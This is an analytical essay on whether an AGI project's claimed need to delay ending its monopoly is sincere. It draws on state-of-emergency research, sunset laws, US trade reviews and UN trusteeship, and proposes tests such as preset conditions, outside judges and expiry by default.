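Insincerity and unfalsifiability are separate problems with different remedies. Honest leaders can make a safety argument that no evidence could disprove, and outsiders can check a cynical leader's claim and find it true. An outside judge helps with insincerity. But a judge asked only whether release *could* be dangerous will probably always say yes, so the members also need to agree in advance on what would count as safe enough.

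### If each review might end the monopoly

If each five-yearly review has a 20% chance of ending the monopoly, the monopoly has about a 33% chance (0.8^5) of surviving 25 years. If each review has only a 5% chance of ending it, the chance of surviving that long rises to about 77%.

The chance may also fall as the project gains allies, outsiders lose their expertise, and people get used to the arrangement. In the last row of the table, the chance starts at 20% and halves at every review.

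| Chance that a review ends the monopoly | Survive 25 years | Survive 50 years | Never end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every time | 33% | 11% | 0% |
| 5% every time | 77% | 60% | 0% |
| 20%, then 10%, 5% and so on | 66% | 65% | 65% |

A monopoly with a constant 5% chance of ending at each review will end eventually, though it may take a very long time. If the chance instead starts at 20% and halves at each later review, about two thirds of monopolies last forever. Those chances add up to only 40%, so the chance that the monopoly ever ends can't be higher than that. More than half of its overall chance of ending comes from the first review, so founders who can get only one rigorous review should insist that it be the first.

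It is also risky to judge reviews by the monopolies that have already lasted a long time, because this underestimates how often reviews end monopolies. If half of all monopolies faced a 20% chance of being ended at each review and half faced a 5% chance, about 70% of those remaining after 25 years would be from the 5% group.

### Emergency powers

Governments that take emergency powers also cite a danger, promise that the powers are temporary, and often decide for themselves when the danger is over. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found them 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If the chance of erosion were 2% in an ordinary year, it would be 3.5% in a year under a state of emergency.

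Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) explains the two researchers' method and reports an earlier estimate of 59%. They used ratings by more than 3,000 experts from the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) Institute to identify 54 cases where democracy had eroded substantially or broken down. They compared these cases with records of declared emergencies, and adjusted for other influences such as economic development and inequality. When a serious decline coincided with an emergency, democracy went on to collapse in 86% of cases.

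Part of this association may not be causal. A country with a violent insurgency is more likely both to declare an emergency and to lose its democracy, and adjusting for inequality wouldn't fully correct for that. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) accepts that an emergency may be a symptom of democratic decline as well as a cause. Case studies have a worse selection problem. The Israel Democracy Institute links emergency powers to democratic decline in five countries, including India and Hungary, but its comparison includes only countries where democracy eroded, so it can't show how often countries use such powers and then give them up.

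Good Authority adds that new leaders who defeat an authoritarian may keep the emergency powers while they establish themselves. Similarly, replacing the head of an AGI project might not end the project's monopoly.

American national emergencies are usually much milder. Most let the president block trade and freeze foreign property. Each lapses after a year unless the president renews it. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 33 that presidents declared between November 1979 and 14 September 2001. By mid-2026 presidents had ended 22 of them and were still renewing nine. One expired in 2013, and no president seems to have renewed or ended the remaining one, declared in 1980.

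Most of these emergencies ended, but some ended only formally because new ones replaced them. Presidents revoked at least four of the 22 in the same orders that declared their replacements, and the one that expired in 2013 also had a replacement.

The oldest emergency dates from 1979, when Iranian revolutionaries took American embassy staff hostage. Iran freed them in January 1981. In November 2025 President Trump renewed the emergency because relations with Iran were still not normal and the two countries were still carrying out their 1981 agreements, according to the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2025). The Federation of American Scientists quotes a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that the emergency continued largely to help settle who owned the former Shah's assets. That may be a good reason to keep some legal power, but it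 has little to do with the original danger.

Presidents have also kept renewing a separate emergency over Iran, declared in 1995. It technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal was late. The Trump administration (2026) extended it again in March, saying that Iran still posed an extraordinary threat.

The yearly expiry date on emergency powers is a weak limit because the president who holds the powers also decides whether to renew them. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, as Trump did twice in 2019.

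### Whether expiry dates end laws

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, found that most of the temporary laws he studied in Israel had expired, although many people assume that legislatures nearly always renew such laws.

The exceptions may be the laws that matter most here. Shomrim's *The political turmoil* describes Israeli temporary provisions that became contentious, including a ban on family reunification. It also reports that when a committee was considering another extension of a 2011 security levy, one member suggested dropping the pretence and making it permanent. An AGI monopoly would probably have more in common with these laws than with a minor one that nobody cares to renew.

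Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues (2005) explain in *Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses* why expiry dates often disappoint people who want less regulation. A deadline is supposed to make a law's supporters justify it again, but it mostly gives them notice to prepare. They usually include the relevant ministry and interest groups, which are organized and know the subject, while the people who would benefit from ending the law are scattered.

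They also found that reviewers tend to examine whether a law achieves its purpose and give less attention to its costs. Reviewers of an AGI project could make the same mistake by considering only whether the monopoly prevents misuse. They should also consider the harm the monopoly does, including the loss of medicines that companies could have developed with wider access and the growing risk that someone uses the project to seize power.

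People are also more willing to keep an existing restriction than to approve a new one. Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020), in *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, asked 1,206 Jewish Israelis about letting the security service use physical force in interrogations. When the policy was new, 59.2% approved it. When it was already in place, 74.8% would extend it, and whether it had existed for six months or five years made little difference. The researchers didn't tell participants whether the policy had worked, though they suggest that some may have assumed it had.

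In another of their experiments, people could reject the policy, approve it permanently or approve it temporarily. Only 17.5% approved it permanently, while 43.8% approved it temporarily. Together, these results suggest that calling a monopoly "interim" could win over people who would not accept a permanent one, and that many of them would later vote to extend it. However, the participants were members of the public, and legislators might behave differently.

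American trade law has a more promising kind of review. The United States puts extra duties on some imports that foreign companies sell at unfairly low prices or that foreign governments subsidize. *Sunset Reviews*, from the US International Trade Commission (USITC), explains that the government must revoke these duties after five years unless the harm would probably continue or return without them. According to USITC's *Understanding Five-Year (Sunset) Reviews*, the Commerce Department decides whether the unfair pricing or subsidies would return, and the Commission decides whether American industry would suffer.

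Sunset reviews of import duties address a question very close to the one about an AGI monopoly, and their outcomes vary. USITC's *Sunset Review Schedule and Disposition* (2013) lists early reviews that ended 14 of 22 orders on bearings and all four on colour picture tubes. In November 2026, the Commission kept duties on steel nails from five countries (USITC, 2026). Officials can study what happened after earlier duties ended, but there is no such record for AGI monopolies because nobody has ever ended one.

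Research on American state governments also suggests that the details of sunset laws matter. Cicero Institute's *New Research* describes a study of state sunset laws from 1963 to 2022. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* reports that these laws work best when the threat of expiry is credible and legislators must actively choose to renew. However, the study measured economic gains, not how often laws lapsed.

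### "Not yet ready" and UN trusteeship

Colonial powers often argued that the people they ruled weren't ready to govern themselves. After the First World War, the Covenant of the League of Nations put some territories under the victors' control because their peoples were "not yet able to stand by themselves". A colonial government that built few secondary schools could then cite the resulting shortage of graduates as a reason to stay.

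After the Second World War, the United Nations placed ten former League of Nations mandates and Italian Somaliland under a trusteeship system. The governing countries had to prepare the inhabitants for self-government or independence and report to a Trusteeship Council. The UN Charter divided the Council equally between countries that ran such territories and countries that didn't. The Council also accepted petitions from the inhabitants and sent missions to inspect conditions.

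Outside judges could be too cautious as well. In 1954 a UN mission thought Tanganyika, now mainland Tanzania, could govern itself within 20 to 25 years. Britain objected even to that timetable, but Tanganyika became independent in 1961. When the UN gave Italy the job of preparing Somaliland for independence, it set a ten-year deadline. Somaliland became independent in 1960, a few months early.

In December 1960 the General Assembly rejected this argument in Resolution 1514, by 89 votes to none with nine abstentions. The resolution declared that a lack of preparation "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". The last of the eleven trusteeships ended in 1994, when Palau left the system. Palau had been part of a group of Pacific islands that the United States ran as a "strategic" territory, so the United States answered to the Security Council, where it had a veto. A long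 dispute over the ban on nuclear weapons in Palau's constitution also contributed to the delay.

Outside supervision may not deserve most of the credit. Britain and France gave up many ordinary colonies in the same years without the Trusteeship Council's involvement. There was also a selection effect, because countries mostly accepted supervision for territories that had belonged to defeated enemies. A state that badly wanted to keep its territory could stay out of the system, as South Africa did when it refused to put South West Africa, now Namibia, under trusteeship.

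A project couldn't simply adopt Resolution 1514's rule, either. People have a right to govern their own country, even if they might do it badly, but nobody has a similar right to an AI that can design a pandemic virus, because that would endanger everyone else. Lack of readiness can be a legitimate reason to delay releasing such a capability, but the project shouldn't be the only judge of it.

### Tests of good-faith delay

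This evidence suggests five tests for a project that says it needs more time.

A project that delays its dissolution on safety grounds should state beforehand what conditions would end the delay. The conditions should concern a particular model and defences that someone can test, so that a better model doesn't restart the delay.

Someone outside the project should judge whether it has met the conditions set for it. The judge needs full access to the models and a budget the project can't cut, and should gain nothing from renewal. American presidents have renewed national emergencies for decades, partly because nobody else has to approve the renewals.

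The project's authority should expire by default. Otherwise its supporters can win just by preventing a decision.

The project should release what is already safe. If it withholds a chemistry tutor for schoolchildren because a different model could design a nerve agent, safety is probably not its only motive. This is the easiest test for outsiders to apply, because they don't need to know exactly how dangerous the nerve-agent model is.

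Finally, the project should work to meet its own conditions. If its leaders say that hospitals aren't ready, they should be helping hospitals prepare.

The table applies these tests to the four positions.

| Test | Keep the monopoly | Disperse it | Release in stages | Keep only safety functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions beforehand | Name the results that would end it | Set a date and a security standard for successors | Set pass marks before each trial | Say what would make each power unnecessary |
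| Outside judge | Experts with no stake in the project | A regulator independent of the project and its successors | A team that attacks the defences | Auditors whom the safety body can't dismiss |
| Expiry by default | The legal monopoly lapses | The break-up goes ahead | Hosted access widens | Each power lapses separately |
| Partial release | License low-risk uses to others | Transfer low-risk work first | Release each capability that passes | Stop restricting training that proves harmless |
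| Work by the holder | Pay for better defences | Help successors secure their data centres | Help defenders who failed | Develop less intrusive inspections |

Anyone who wants to keep the monopoly whatever happens fails the first test by definition. But a defender of the monopoly who names realistic conditions for ending it is close to supporting staged release with a very long first stage.

People who want to disperse the project's powers can also make an unfalsifiable argument. If the project abuses its power, that proves them right, and if it behaves well, they can say it is hiding its intentions. They should therefore say what evidence would persuade them to postpone a break-up, such as an audit showing that two of the three successors couldn't protect their weights.

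If a safety body finds no secret data centres, its inspections may be deterring people, or nobody may have wanted to build one. Members could hide some chips to test whether the inspectors find them. That would show how well the inspectors detect hidden chips, but not how many people would cheat without inspections.

Passing these tests doesn't prove that a project is sincere, because a clever leader could set conditions that sound reasonable but are almost impossible to meet. Failing several of the tests would still be a good reason to stop trusting the project's own estimates.

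### When expiry would be dangerous

The most serious objection is that expiry by default could force a release that really is dangerous. Defences may not be ready by the chosen date, even if everyone has worked honestly.

The default matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose release would be dangerous at 20% of reviews, and the outside judge can't reach a conclusion in a third of cases, whether or not release would be dangerous, but is always right in the rest. If an inconclusive review leads to release, about 6.7% of reviews end in a dangerous release. If it leads to renewal, about 26.7% end in a needless renewal. Renewal is the better default if a dangerous release is more than four times as bad as a needless renewal.

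Restricting access is surely the right default for the weights of a model that can design pandemic viruses, but perhaps not for a hosted service. Hosted access could therefore widen by default, as in the charter suggested for staged release, while weights stay private until the judge approves their release. This protects against the worst mistakes, but the most powerful capabilities could stay with the project forever.

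Another reply is that expiry can change who controls the AGI without giving anyone else a copy. A different body could take over the data centres and keep the weights private. If unready defences always gave the project more time, its leaders would have a reason to leave them unready, and a handover at the deadline would also remove that reason. But the new body might be less competent or more dangerous, so the members would have to choose and prepare it well before the deadline.

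Members could also allow short extensions, perhaps of six months, each requiring a larger majority than the last. An honest project facing an unexpected problem could probably get one or two. Further extensions would be increasingly hard to get, so members might refuse one while a real danger remained.

The takeover would work only if the project's leaders complied or somebody could force them to. In 1966 the UN General Assembly ended South Africa's mandate over South West Africa and made the territory the UN's direct responsibility. South Africa stayed anyway, and the territory did not become independent, as Namibia, until 1990.
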